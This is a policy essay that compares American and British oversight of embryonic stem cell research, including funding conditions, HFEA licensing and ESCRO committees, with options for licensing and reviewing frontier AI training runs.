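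Since 1999, federal officials have approved the use of these cells, limited it to old lines, opened it to new ones, lost that power for a few weeks in court, and closed the list again, while the two prohibitions have stayed the same. Congress can restrain officials, and it has blocked some proposed changes to the general rules for federal grants, but Wilson (2026) warns in *Paused but Not Stopped* that the block expires on December 11.

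This flexibility would let an agency tighten its conditions on AI within weeks of an alarming discovery, which is an advantage in a fast-moving field. The agency could also drop them just as fast after an election. A company that reserves its chips a year ahead could not know which conditions would apply when it started training.

### What the limits did to American science

Scientists predicted in 2001 that the United States would fall behind. Furman and colleagues tested this by counting citations. They traced who later cited the main papers on human embryonic stem cells from before Bush's policy, as listed in an NIH report. They compared these with early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off that biologists discovered at about the same time and that the policy did not affect.

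They used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that foreign citations to both groups of papers double, and that American citations to the RNA papers double as well. One would then expect American citations to the stem cell papers to double too. If they grow by only a quarter, they reach 1.25 times their starting level instead of 2, a shortfall of 37.5%. Furman and colleagues estimated that the actual shortfall was 35–40%, mostly between 2001 and 2003. American research then recovered, led by scientists at elite universities and those with foreign partners, who could find other money or work with cells that federal grants didn't cover.

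Three years later, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant overall effect. Of the 1,847 papers they collected on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010, 34% had an author in the United States, compared with 29% in other stem cell research over the same years and 34% in RNA interference. Using a smaller body of evidence, *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* also found no decline in the relative output or impact of American work.

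These results conflict less than they seem to. Vakili and colleagues also found an early lag, but scientists around the world published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the first five years, so the lag barely affects the total for the decade. Vakili and colleagues also credit each paper to every country with an author on it. Almost 30% of the American papers had a foreign co-author, and some of the work behind those papers may have been done abroad because of the policy.

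It is also hard to say what share of embryonic stem cell papers the United States would have had without the limits. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy*, found that its share rose from 22% in 1998–2001 to 31% in 2006–2008, while its share of RNA interference papers fell from 47% to 34%. The stem cell share might otherwise have risen further, because an American laboratory had made the field's founding discovery.

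The limits had a clearer effect on the work they targeted. Vakili and colleagues report that Moon and Cho found that American scientists' part in deriving new lines fell by about 6% relative to their embryonic stem cell research as a whole, while countries with looser rules did more of this work. Other funding, including California's $3 billion programme, made up much of the difference. *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* reports that the programme increased the state's stem cell publications by a fifth.

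Vakili and colleagues' most useful comparison for AI is with countries that restricted the research itself, typically by making it illegal. Ten such countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, produced only 11% of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells but 28% of its other stem cell papers. Classifying the countries took some judgement, and public opinion there probably discouraged the work too, but the gap is large and no comparable one appears for the United States. Withholding federal money slowed American scientists for two or three years and led some of them to move, whereas prohibition seems to have kept many scientists out of the field.

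### What public money could buy in AI

Stem cell biologists at ordinary American universities depended on NIH funding, but frontier developers pay for training with money from investors and customers. A ban on federal funding for training runs would therefore prohibit almost nothing. It also would not affect what the government spends on using AI. An agency's chatbot subscription helps pay for the company's next model, but under the reasoning in *Sherley*, the subscription is a separate project from the training, and giving the company an incentive to train does not count as funding the training.

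The 2009 stem cell conditions are a better precedent, because they apply to the origin of something that scientists want to use. Congress could bar agencies from buying access to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP unless a federal reviewer approved the training run before it began. The company would pay for the training itself, as Geron paid for Thomson's work, and would need approval only if it wanted to sell to the government. Models trained before the law took effect could stay on an approved list, as the old cell lines did. They would go out of date much sooner than the cell lines, so the government would soon be buying mainly reviewed models.

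An executive order of July 2025 offers some precedent for setting conditions on the models that agencies buy. It required agencies to buy only language models that were truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Those conditions apply to a finished model's answers, which an agency can sample for itself. A condition on the training run would instead require a record from before the run.

The drafters would face the *Sherley* problem almost immediately. A base model resembles a stem cell line because a company produces it once, at great expense, and then makes many products from it. Suppose a reviewer approves the pre-training run, and the company later uses just as much computing power on reinforcement learning that the application never mentioned. The product qualifies if "training" means only the pre-training run, but not if it means the whole process. The law would also have to address models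 trained on the outputs of an unapproved model.

A stem cell scientist could avoid the federal conditions by equipping a second laboratory. Training two frontier models, one reviewed for the government and one unreviewed for everybody else, would be much more expensive, so a developer might submit its main model for review. It could also sell the government an older model, or stop selling to it.

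Most developers could afford to turn the money down. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even $200 million is only 2% of the $10 billion in AI spending that the FRONTIER Act uses to single out the largest developers. Government work may be worth more to a company than the contract price, since it reassures other customers, but a developer that believed it would lose several months' lead over a competitor because of review would probably refuse the contract. The government might then give way first. NIH could do without a particular cell line, but the Defense Department would soon ask for an exemption if every leading model were off limits.

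Land and computing facilities might give the government more leverage, because a developer needs them before it can train anything. In July 2025, the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private AI data centres. A lease could require the tenant to submit every training run above a set size for review, and the department could still enforce that condition years after the tenant had built the data centre. Scientists already have to describe their projects when they apply for time on a public supercomputer, so reviewers could add questions about risk to the application. However, most of these users are academics, whose runs are far smaller than a frontier developer's.

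Tax relief is the one form of public support that almost every developer receives. A profitable company that deducts $1 billion of training costs saves $210 million at the federal rate of 21%. Congress could allow the deduction only for runs that a reviewer had approved beforehand. But a company with no profits owes no income tax and would lose little in the short term. Losing a sales tax exemption would affect it sooner. Many states exempt data centre equipment, and in a state that charges 6%, the exemption on $10 billion of chips is worth $600 million. A state could grant that exemption only to companies that promise to submit training runs for review. But neighbouring states would be quick to offer the same exemption without the promise.

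These conditions also have constitutional limits. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that Congress may decide what its money pays for, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. American courts have not settled how far training a model counts as speech. A rule about only the model an agency buys would be easier to defend than one that made a contractor submit all its training runs. NIH's conditions were similarly modest, since they let scientists use private money as they liked if they kept it separate from federal money. At least one embryo researcher in the 1990s failed to keep them separate.

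The *Sherley* case suggests that if the government required review through its contracts, it would not have to find every breach by itself. Sherley and Deisher could go to court because they competed for the grants. Similarly, a developer that had put its own training run through review would have the motive, and probably the right, to challenge a contract awarded to a competitor that had not.

### Stanford's review of AI grants

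Stanford University has tried the funding method on AI research. Its Ethics and Society Review covers grants from a large AI institute at the university, and the institute does not release the money until the review is complete. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues designed the review and then studied it in *ESR* (2021).

Applicants add a short statement to their proposal describing the risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how their design follows them. The organisers began asking for the principles and design choices after early applicants spent their statements arguing that the risks were unlikely. After the institute chooses the proposals it wants to fund, at least two professors from a mixed panel read each one. The panel clears some proposals straight away and asks the other applicants to respond.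 It can advise against a grant, but the institute makes the final decision.

Under federal rules, university ethics boards are not supposed to consider the long-term effects of applying a study's findings, but the new panel does. For example, when a team wanted to build AI tutors to keep students enrolled, the panel asked whether the software might learn to focus on the students who were easiest to keep and whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. The team promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present and to test them on varied groups of students.

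In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked all six large projects and ten of the small ones for a further response, and eventually supported every proposal. Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the leaders of the 35 small projects, of whom 23 replied. 58% of respondents said that the review had influenced the design of their research, rising to 67% among those the panel had asked for a further response. All respondents were willing to go through the process again, although 37% of those whose proposals had passed at the first reading would do so only if they had to.

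In interviews, only four of 16 researchers could name a specific change they had made, and two of those changes were substantial. One team reorganised its whole project around privacy. Another researcher said that the panel's comments on data collection might have been useful, but the data had already been collected. This is limited evidence for reviewing early, and it suggests that even a review at the funding stage can come too late.

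The survey has weaknesses. A third of the project leaders did not reply, and nobody had measured the researchers' habits before the review began. Some researchers had applied to the programme because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The people who ran the panel also wrote the study, although they had outsiders conduct the interviews. The figures record what researchers thought of the process, not whether any project did less harm.

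For a review of frontier training, the biggest gap in the evidence is that the panel never refused anyone. At least one member wanted to veto several projects, and most of the researchers surveyed thought the panel should be able to reject a proposal, but nobody found out what a determined applicant would do after a refusal. Bernstein and colleagues answer the worry that such a panel threatens academic freedom by saying that a researcher who dislikes its decision can look for money elsewhere, but frontier developers already have money from other sources.

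## Requiring a licence before work starts

A licensing law also applies to people who don't need public funding. In the United Kingdom, anyone who creates, keeps or uses a human embryo outside the body without a licence commits a crime.

### From the Warnock report to the 1990 Act

In 1984, Mary Warnock's committee recommended that Parliament permit embryo research only under licence from a new statutory authority, and make unlicensed research a crime. Three of the 16 members wanted no research on embryos. In a passage that the HFEA's *Embryo research in the UK* (2011) quotes, the committee argued that the public would doubt the authority's independence unless its members came from a wide range of backgrounds, with lay people well represented.

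Parliament took six years to act on the report. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by a large majority for a bill that would have banned research on embryos, and opponents defeated it only by using up the available time. In the same year, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing authority, which inspected laboratories and approved projects without legal power. *‘No nameless horrors’* (Fleischer, 2024) quotes Warnock explaining that year why everyone wanted a law. The public wanted to know that "no nameless horrors" were going on in laboratories, and scientists wanted to get on with their work. Scientists also knew that the likely alternative was a ban. Frontier developers will be less keen on licences as long as they face no such threat.

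The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* was the first law of its kind, and the HFEA began work in 1991. Parliament made the main moral decisions itself by listing the purposes that could justify research and some things that no licence could allow, such as placing a research embryo in a woman or keeping one past the 14-day limit. The HFEA decides whether each project fits these rules, and it can update its code of practice without a new law. *The Legacy of the Warnock Report* (2021) calls the model remarkably resilient and notes that regulators now use it in other areas of medicine.

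Parliament also controlled who could sit on the authority. The chair and deputy chair may not be doctors or people who have worked with embryos or funded research on them. Under the 1990 Act, the health secretary must choose at least a third but fewer than half of the other members from those groups, which means four or five if there are twelve other members. These members can explain the science to their colleagues but are too few to outvote them.

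### How a project gets its licence

The HFEA's *Applying for a research licence* sets out the procedure. A scientist first sends an enquiry, and HFEA staff explain what the Licence Committee will expect. The scientist then needs approval from an independent research ethics committee. Each project must also have a "person responsible", who answers for the conduct of the work and has to pass an assessment on the law before taking up the role. The application fee is £500 to £750.

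The application has to pass two legal tests. One is that the research must appear to the HFEA to be "necessary or desirable" for at least one aim on Parliament's list. The 1990 Act named five aims, mostly to do with fertility and inherited disease. Parliament added three in 2001, covering serious disease and the basic study of how embryos develop. This test is fairly easy to pass, since a project need only be desirable for increasing knowledge about embryos. Of the 24 projects with a licence in 2010, 18 relied on that aim.

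The other, stricter test is that the use of human embryos must itself be necessary, so applicants have to explain why they could not use animal embryos or other kinds of cell. Outside scientists then review whether the research matters, whether anyone has already done it, and whether it needs the number and type of embryos requested. According to a ministerial answer reproduced in UKPOL's *Lord Alton of Liverpool* (2016), these reviewers are paid £189.67 per review, and the committee may overrule them.

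If the reviews are satisfactory, inspectors visit the laboratory, meet the team and go through its protocols. The committee then bases its decision on the application, the reviews and the inspection report. Each project needs its own licence, which lasts up to three years. A renewal gets the same scrutiny as a new application.

Every licence carries standard conditions. Under the HFEA's *Revised standard licence conditions* (2022), a laboratory may not use embryos obtained for a research project for any other purpose. Trained staff must explain the project to donors in terms they can easily understand, including that someone could patent a discovery and the donors would get nothing. Donors must also be able to discuss the project with someone who is not directly involved in their treatment.

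The 1990 Act requires the HFEA to notify an applicant before it refuses a licence, and gives the applicant 28 days to ask to make representations. If the HFEA still refuses, the applicant can have an appeals committee reconsider the case, and can then appeal to the High Court on a point of law. Working without a licence carries up to two years in prison, as does knowingly or recklessly giving false information to obtain one. Doing something no licence could permit, such as keeping an embryo past the limit, carries up to ten years.

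The licensing system is small, with 24 projects at 23 centres in 2010. The HFEA said in 2011 that a decision could take up to three months. It now aims to process most applications within four months of receiving all the information, and its committee considers applications every other month.

The HFEA also rarely rejects research applications. Parallel Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2023) reproduces a minister's statement that the Licence Committee had rejected none since March 2011. In 2016 the government attributed this to HFEA staff, who work with applicants to fix problems before the committee sees the application. That is plausible, and scientists who know the rules are unlikely to spend months on a hopeless proposal. But a committee that approves whatever its staff send it could have the same record. Distinguishing between these explanations requires seeing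 what happened to applications before the committee decided on them.

### Editing genes at the Francis Crick Institute

Kathy Niakan's team at the Francis Crick Institute in London studied how some cells in an early embryo form the fetus while others form the placenta. She wanted to use CRISPR/Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to disable particular genes, starting with one called OCT4, and see whether embryos could develop without them. The project had held a licence since 2005, and the current one ran until March 2016, so Niakan applied to renew it with gene editing added. The minutes and inspection report in the HFEA's *Licence Committee* (2016) cover the review of her application.

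Two inspectors visited on October 20, 2015. They checked how the laboratory labelled and stored embryos, and whether its procedures would stop it from keeping an embryo too long. They also noticed that a new incubator, in a room shared with other research groups, had no lock. Niakan promised not to use the incubator until it had one. Over the previous three years her project had received 736 embryos and thawed 367, of which 118 were good enough to use.

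The scientific reviewers were harder to satisfy. One doubted that Niakan could obtain enough normal embryos at the one-cell stage, and so did not support the research. The other asked whether the design used as few embryos as possible, and later suggested RNA interference as an alternative to CRISPR. Niakan answered both reviewers at length.

The committee met on January 14, 2016 with four members, including a geneticist as chair and a bishop as his deputy. They decided that the research needed human embryos because some of the genes being studied are not active in mouse embryos at the same stage, and because stem cells cannot reproduce everything that happens in an embryo. They preferred CRISPR to the reviewer's alternative. They also decided that doubts about the supply of embryos should not affect the licence. This is a little surprising, since an experiment that fails for lack of suitable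 embryos still destroys the ones it uses. But Niakan had proposed to work in stages, estimating the number of embryos for each and continuing only if the results justified it.

The remaining problem was that the HFEA wanted ethics approval before it granted a licence, but the ethics committee had told Niakan to get the licence first. After several discussions, the ethics committee accepted her application for review in December, but it had not yet decided when the Licence Committee met. Twelve weeks after the inspection, the Licence Committee renewed the licence for three years on condition that no gene editing began until the HFEA had proof of ethics approval. BioNews' *HFEA grants permission to genetically edit human embryos* described the licence as the first of its kind for a British researcher.

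The review made a difference, because the reviewers got answers they would not otherwise have had and the committee imposed a condition that mattered. But despite one reviewer's objection, the committee approved everything Niakan asked for, and the case does not show what the HFEA would do with a project it thought unacceptable.

### Did clear rules help British science?

Many people in the field thought so. After the Crick decision, the lawyer James Lawford Davies told the Science Media Centre that the law had ensured proper scrutiny and still let the work go ahead promptly. The UK Government, reviewing the Act in the 2000s, concluded that it had let science flourish within agreed limits and had promoted public confidence. Both had a stake in the system, and neither measured what would have happened without it, but their views fit the history. British scientists worked legally on projects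 that some other countries prohibited, and Parliament never returned to the ban it had almost passed in 1985. The claim about investment is weaker, since private money may have come to Britain simply because the work was legal there, as it could also have been in a country with no embryo law.

The HFEA was slower when an application raised a question that Parliament had not foreseen. In November 2006 two teams applied to make embryos for stem cell research by putting human nuclei into animal eggs, because human eggs were scarce. The HFEA held a public consultation before considering the applications, and the teams got their licences in January 2008. In its *Fifth Report*, the House of Commons Select Committee on Science and Technology agreed that Parliament should settle the wider issue of hybrid embryos, but thought that the HFEA should have used its own judgement where its legal advice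 allowed, and that failing to do so undermined an independent regulator.

The HFEA itself now says that the law is out of date. *Modernising fertility law* (2023) points out that Parliament has updated the Act only once, in 2008. The HFEA has to inspect every clinic at least once every two years, however good the clinic's record, and it cannot impose fines. It wants patients to be able to donate embryos to a research bank, and it wants a simpler appeals process. Most of its proposals are about fertility clinics. Progress Educational Trust (2023) complained that the consultation behind them gave the impression that research was an afterthought, and wanted more flexible inspections for researchers too.

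The praise and the complaints are mostly about different situations. A proposal that fits an existing category can get a licence in a few months, even if it uses a controversial new technique. One that fits no category can take more than a year, and an amendment to the Act can take decades. Novel cases are rare in embryo research, but in AI nearly every frontier training run is meant to produce something new.

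### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes an independent agency in the United States that would issue three kinds of licence.

A developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the level at which the EU requires a notice. The application would contain detailed plans for managing risks during development and deployment, including a way to shut the system down. Data centres and cloud companies would need a compute licence if they could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second, and they would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were. Anyone building a product on a licensed model would need an application licence and would have to declare the product's purpose. The agency would automatically approve products that closely resembled existing ones.

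The compute licence would cover very many organisations. At 10¹⁷ operations per second, a data centre would need 10⁸ seconds, or just over three years, to perform 10²⁵ operations. About a hundred Nvidia H100 chips, released in 2022, can reach that speed, so many universities and ordinary businesses would need a licence for equipment that could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time. A higher limit would keep the number of licences manageable, but developers might then spread a run over several smaller sites.

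ControlAI would also prohibit certain capabilities outright, even in models below the compute threshold: surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, escaping designated environments, and improving or developing other AI systems. These prohibitions correspond to what no HFEA licence can allow, but like SAFE's limits on capabilities, they are hard to apply before a model exists. People would also disagree about whether a finished model surpassed human intelligence in general tasks. The ban on AI developing AI is easier to understand, but it would outlaw a practice the leading developers already rely on.

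Under ControlAI's proposal, the president would nominate the agency's commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, with neither party holding more than a bare majority of the seats. A separate board of experts would set the thresholds and could order a dangerous model shut down. The proposal doesn't limit how many commissioners come from AI companies, whereas British law requires a balance between people from inside and outside the regulated field. Since fees from AI companies might also fund the agency, a rule like the British one would be a sensible addition.

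Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes separate licences for hardware, training and deployment, but also suggests a lighter system in which a government licenses only deployment and makes the licence depend on how the developer trained the model. Congress could attach such conditions to the release approvals in the MONITOR Act. A developer would then have to follow the training rules from the start or risk having a model it could not sell. But like any release review, this would do little about internal use or the theft of a model during training.

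### Why drug approval fits AI badly

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of drug regulation, thinks the usual comparison with the FDA needs more care. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go on to the next stage. The tests matter because the regulator can refuse approval, and their results give it grounds for doing so.

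Approval works for drugs partly because a drug stays the same. Regulators can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. An AI model changes whenever someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools. Each change can alter the risk, so it is unclear when a model becomes a new product that needs its own approval.

Regulators also know roughly what harm a drug might cause. They expect some drugs to damage the liver, for instance, and have well-tested ways to measure how often this happens. People can list some disasters that frontier AI might cause but cannot estimate how likely they are, and there may be others nobody has imagined. Tests tend to cover the dangers that testers have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell recall that American regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not test for a severe enough fall in house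 prices.

A regulator must also be able to see what companies are doing. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no AI regulator has anything comparable. Even the FDA has trouble with oversight after approval. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, their manufacturers had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. A country that strictly controls its own developers is also still exposed to models from countries with looser rules.

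Some of Carpenter and Ezell's evidence favours licensing. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, and the runs use so much computing power that data centre operators could detect them. Drug companies behave well towards the FDA because they will soon need its approval for another product, and AI developers would have the same incentive. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that drug approval took decades to develop, starting in 1906 with a law that gave the government no power to keep a new drug off the market. They do not regard the obstacles as permanent. They hoped that lighter rules would make the industry easier to observe, and the reporting laws that the EU and several American states have adopted should do that.

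A licence on the British model would avoid part of this problem, because it is not approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense. The HFEA asks why the research needs embryos, how many it needs, and whether the laboratory is fit to do the work, but it does not ask for test results. An AI reviewer could similarly ask whether the developer had secured its data centre and isolated its test environment, and could check the answers before training began. Such a licence would improve how developers conduct a run, but it would not establish that the resulting model was safe, which is what most supporters of AI licences want to know.

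### Could an American agency issue such licences?

An agency would first need a new law. The Institute for Law & AI examined whether the government could track and license the creation of frontier models under its existing powers and concluded, in short, that it could not. The most promising source of authority was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that President Biden used in 2023 to make developers report on their training runs. In theory, the government could also use it to allocate scarce chips to companies that met licensing conditions. The institute thought this unlikely because no president had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. The federal government's improvised controls of 2026 apply to finished models, so they do not cover training runs.

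Mark and Scher (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Governing AI R&D* using the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it regulates a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court relied on the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using a vaguely worded law to push power companies away from coal. Licensing frontier AI would almost certainly count as a major question. Because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, Congress would have to state plainly that the agency could refuse a training run.

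The agency would then have to write rules, which is a slow process in the United States. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a draft, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House can take another 90 days to review the final version. These steps alone can last 210 to 240 days, or nearly a year if a complicated rule needs 180 days of comment. The agency also needs time to draft the rule and answer the comments. Congress can shorten or waive most of this process. Otherwise, the threshold could be a year old by the time the agency applies it to new models.

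Free speech is the less predictable problem. An order that forbids speech in advance is a "prior restraint", which American courts nearly always reject unless the government can prove that the speech would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Whether this affects training depends on which parts of an AI model count as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before exporting an encryption program. The courts treated the source code, which people can read, as expression, but an appeals court did not extend this to the machine instructions produced from it. The case never became a binding precedent. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, but not a model's weights, which nobody can read in that way.

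Even if training counts as speech, a licensing system can be lawful. Courts accept one if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. They are more lenient if the rules do not depend on the content of the speech.

The British system would struggle to meet these conditions. "Necessary or desirable" is a vague standard, and the applicant has to show that the research needs embryos. An American version would need narrower grounds for refusal, and the agency would have to prove them. A limit on computing power or a requirement to guard the weights should cause little difficulty, because it applies regardless of what the model will output. But if the agency refused a run because the training data included research on viruses, it would have to show that the restriction was narrowly tailored to a compelling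 interest. Mark and Scher believe that preventing biological weapons could qualify, since the Supreme Court did not require the government to prove that an attack was near before banning people from training terrorist groups. They are less confident that every court would accept the risk of losing control of an AI system as a compelling interest, because it may seem too abstract.

### What a training licence could copy

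The role of "person responsible" would be one of the easiest features to copy. At the Crick, Niakan had a personal legal duty to make sure that her staff were suitable, used proper methods and kept to the licence. An AI developer could name an executive with the same duties for each training run. The HFEA complains that the law gives the person responsible heavy duties but no formal power to change anything, and makes no provision for a deputy. The AI executive should therefore be able to stop a run without asking the chief executive, and a deputy must have the same power when the executive is unavailable, such as at night.

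It would also be useful to license each project separately. A licence could state the maximum computing power, the kinds of data, the planned post-training and the ways in which staff may use the model before release. The developer would need a new decision to go beyond these limits, so adding a large amount of unplanned reinforcement learning without one would breach the licence. Training could also proceed in stages, as in Niakan's plan. A reviewer could approve the first part of a run and let the developer continue only after it had tested the partly trained model.

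The necessity test is harder to adapt. A reviewer could ask why an existing model or a smaller run would not be enough. But a developer trains a general-purpose model for thousands of uses, many of which it cannot name. The developer can also always answer that no existing model is as capable as the one it wants to build.

Inspectors could check a data centre much as they checked Niakan's laboratory. A badly isolated test environment is a similar fault to an incubator without a lock, but more serious. Inspectors would need much more expertise and would have to visit more often. A visit every two years is enough for a laboratory that does similar work year after year, but a training run may be over in three months.

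Criminal liability suits some AI rules better than others. Training above a fixed amount of compute without a licence would be a fairly clear offence, because a court could establish how much compute the company had used. An offence of creating an unreasonable risk would be unclear, since experts would give the jury conflicting opinions about what was reasonable. The British offence of giving false information may be the most valuable to copy. A reviewer would depend heavily on what the developer said about its own plans, and executives who might ignore a fine would take more care if they could go to prison for lying.

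Other parts of the system work only because embryo research is small and slow. If a high threshold limits licences to the few companies at the frontier, the number of cases need not be a problem, but finding reviewers would be. The HFEA can get an independent opinion for less than £200 because many embryologists work at universities and have no financial interest in the result. Many experts on frontier training work for the applicant or its competitors, and a government would have to pay very well to hire them away.

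Delay would also cost far more than it does in embryo research. A developer with $10 billion of chips that lose their value evenly over five years would waste about $670 million by leaving them idle during a four-month review. It could avoid most of this loss by using the chips for other work or by applying early, as Niakan did while her old licence was still running. But a developer that applied early would know less about the planned run.

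The three-year licence and the rarely amended Act suit a subject that changes slowly. Day fourteen marks the same stage of an embryo's development now as it did in 1990. AI developers, however, keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a compute threshold fixed in statute would soon exclude models that its drafters had meant to cover.

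## Setting up specialised review committees

American scientists who worked without federal money had no licensing authority to apply to. In 2005 the National Academies saw little chance that the government would create one soon, so they asked research institutions to oversee the work themselves, as biologists had done in the 1970s when they began joining genes from different organisms. The Academies asked every institution that used human embryonic stem cells to have an Embryonic Stem Cell Research Oversight (ESCRO) committee, whoever funded the research.

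### The gap between existing boards

Institutional review boards (IRBs), which protect human volunteers in research at American universities, had to approve how a clinic obtained eggs or embryos from donors. But once a cell line existed and the scientists using it could not identify the donors, federal rules generally did not treat work on it as research on human subjects, so no IRB had to review it.

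Some of the questions that troubled people most fell into this gap. In *Responsible Oversight of Human Stem Cell Research*, Lomax, Hall and Lo (2007) give two examples they considered beyond an IRB's mission or expertise: whether scientists are justified in using eggs and embryos to make new cell lines, and whether human cells put into an animal's brain might give the animal human characteristics.

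The National Academies let institutions recruit ESCRO members from their IRB but did not want the committee to be a branch of it. They also wanted one body to track all the approvals, since a scientist who mixed human and animal cells might have to satisfy the IRB, the animal care committee and the biosafety committee. Jonathan Moreno, the bioethicist who co-chaired the project, admitted in the National Academies' *Guidelines Released for Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2005) that he and his colleagues had hesitated to recommend "another bureaucratic oversight entity", but they thought the research was novel and controversial enough to justify the burden.

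An AI developer can have a similar gap. Its lawyers check whether it may use the data, its security staff guard the weights, and its testers examine the finished model, but it may be nobody's job to ask whether the company should start the training run.

### Members, duties and classes of project

The National Academies wanted each committee to include experts in developmental biology, stem cell research, molecular biology, assisted reproduction, ethics and law, along with representatives of the public. At first one person from the local community was enough. The National Academies (2007) amended the guidelines after hearing from seven of the new committees. The wording then became "independent representatives of the lay public", as the anthropologist Douglas-Jones notes in *Convene, represent, deliberate?*. In practice, insiders often dominate. Washington University's *Embryonic Stem Cell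 Research Oversight (ESCRO) Committee*, for example, consists of medical school faculty and one outside member.

The committee's main duty was to review proposals. It also had to keep a registry of the institution's stem cell researchers and the cell lines they used. For lines that the institution stored, the registry was to include the donors' medical history, any genetic markers in the cells and proof of the donors' consent. If a scientist imported a line from elsewhere, the committee had to see evidence that an IRB had approved how the original laboratory obtained the embryo. The committee was also supposed to teach researchers the rules.

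The National Academies told committees to sort proposals into three classes:

- **Allowed after notification.** This covered laboratory work in a dish with existing cell lines whose donors the scientist could not identify. The scientist told the committee about the project and sent papers showing where the cells came from and that any other required reviews were complete.
- **Allowed after fuller review.** A scientist needed the committee's approval to derive new cell lines, to put human embryonic stem cells into animals, or to do research in which the donors' identities were easy to find out. Anyone deriving new lines had to explain why science needed them and justify the number of eggs and embryos.
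- **Not allowed for now.** Nobody was to grow a human embryo past the 14-day limit, put human embryonic stem cells into the early embryos of other primates, or put any embryonic stem cells into early human embryos. Nor was anyone to breed animals that had received the human cells.

A committee can usually tell from the protocol which class a project belongs to, because the protocol states which cells the scientist will use, where the cells will go and for how long. The National Academies expected new science to change the list of forbidden work, and proposed a national body that would revise the guidelines from time to time but not judge individual projects. An early critique, *Human embryonic stem cell research*, argued for national review of the research itself. The National Academies preferred local committees largely because American institutions already reviewed human-subjects and animal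 research that way.

### How voluntary rules came to bind

Moreno (2005), in *Final Word*, conceded that the guidelines had no legal force but hoped that institutions, companies and journals would punish violations. The National Academies suggested that funders could check compliance when a scientist applied for money, and that journals could ask for evidence of it before publishing the results. A scientist who ignored the guidelines might then lose grants and publications.

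California turned the guidelines into binding rules. Its voters had approved the state's stem cell programme in November 2004, and a new agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM), ran it. CIRM adopted the guidelines as interim rules in 2005 and replaced them with its own regulations in November 2006. Institutions needed a committee to receive CIRM funding, and CIRM could investigate and penalise violations. According to Douglas-Jones, Connecticut was the only other state to require the committees. The 2021 article *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* confirms that federal rules still did not require institutions to oversee embryo research.

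CIRM often specified a result and let institutions choose how to achieve it. For example, women who gave eggs for research had to show that they understood what they had agreed to, but each research team could decide how to test this, with its IRB's approval. CIRM also accepted cell lines that the NIH or the HFEA had already approved, so local committees did not have to check them again.

These pressures would be weaker in AI. Frontier developers don't need research grants, and they can announce a model without publishing in a journal. Insurers or large customers could insist on a review committee, but they would probably care more about whether the product worked than about how the company had trained it.

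### How the classes changed

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), the field's professional body, publishes its own guidelines. *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* recounts that in 2016 the ISSCR proposed a special review process for all embryo research. In 2021 the society divided research into finer categories. Category 1A is exempt from specialised review, and scientists only have to report work in category 1B. Category 2 needs full review and approval. Category 3A is not currently allowed because it is unsafe or raises unresolved ethical issues, while 3B is prohibited because it lacks a convincing scientific purpose or is widely considered unethical.

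Embryo models, which scientists grow from stem cells to imitate an embryo without fertilising an egg, soon caused problems for this scheme. In 2021 the ISSCR required full review for "integrated" models, which contained the precursors of the embryo proper and of all its supporting tissues, such as the placenta. Scientists only had to report "non-integrated" models, which lacked some of those tissues. The society reasoned that an integrated model might one day develop much like a real embryo in the womb. Few human models existed at the time, so it had to guess how the field would develop.

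Clark, Cook-Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Stem cell-based embryo models*, explain why the distinction failed. Laboratories began making models that skipped the early stages and went straight to the period around implantation. Some developed organised, embryo-like structures without any placental cells. People cared about how far a model could develop, but the rule classified models by the cells they contained, which were no longer a good guide to that.

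In August 2025 the society adopted the group's proposal to require full review for every human embryo model that is three-dimensional and spatially organised, whatever tissues it contains. Under ISSCR's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025), the scientist has to explain why a simpler model would not be enough, propose a time limit and report to the committee as the work proceeds. The committee can extend the limit only if the scientist has kept the committee up to date. The society also exempted flat cultures that scientists previously had to report.

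The ISSCR took four years to notice and correct the mistake, and Parliament has been far slower with the HFEA's Act. A committee that classified training runs only by their inputs, such as computing power, could make the same mistake and would probably have less than four years to correct it.

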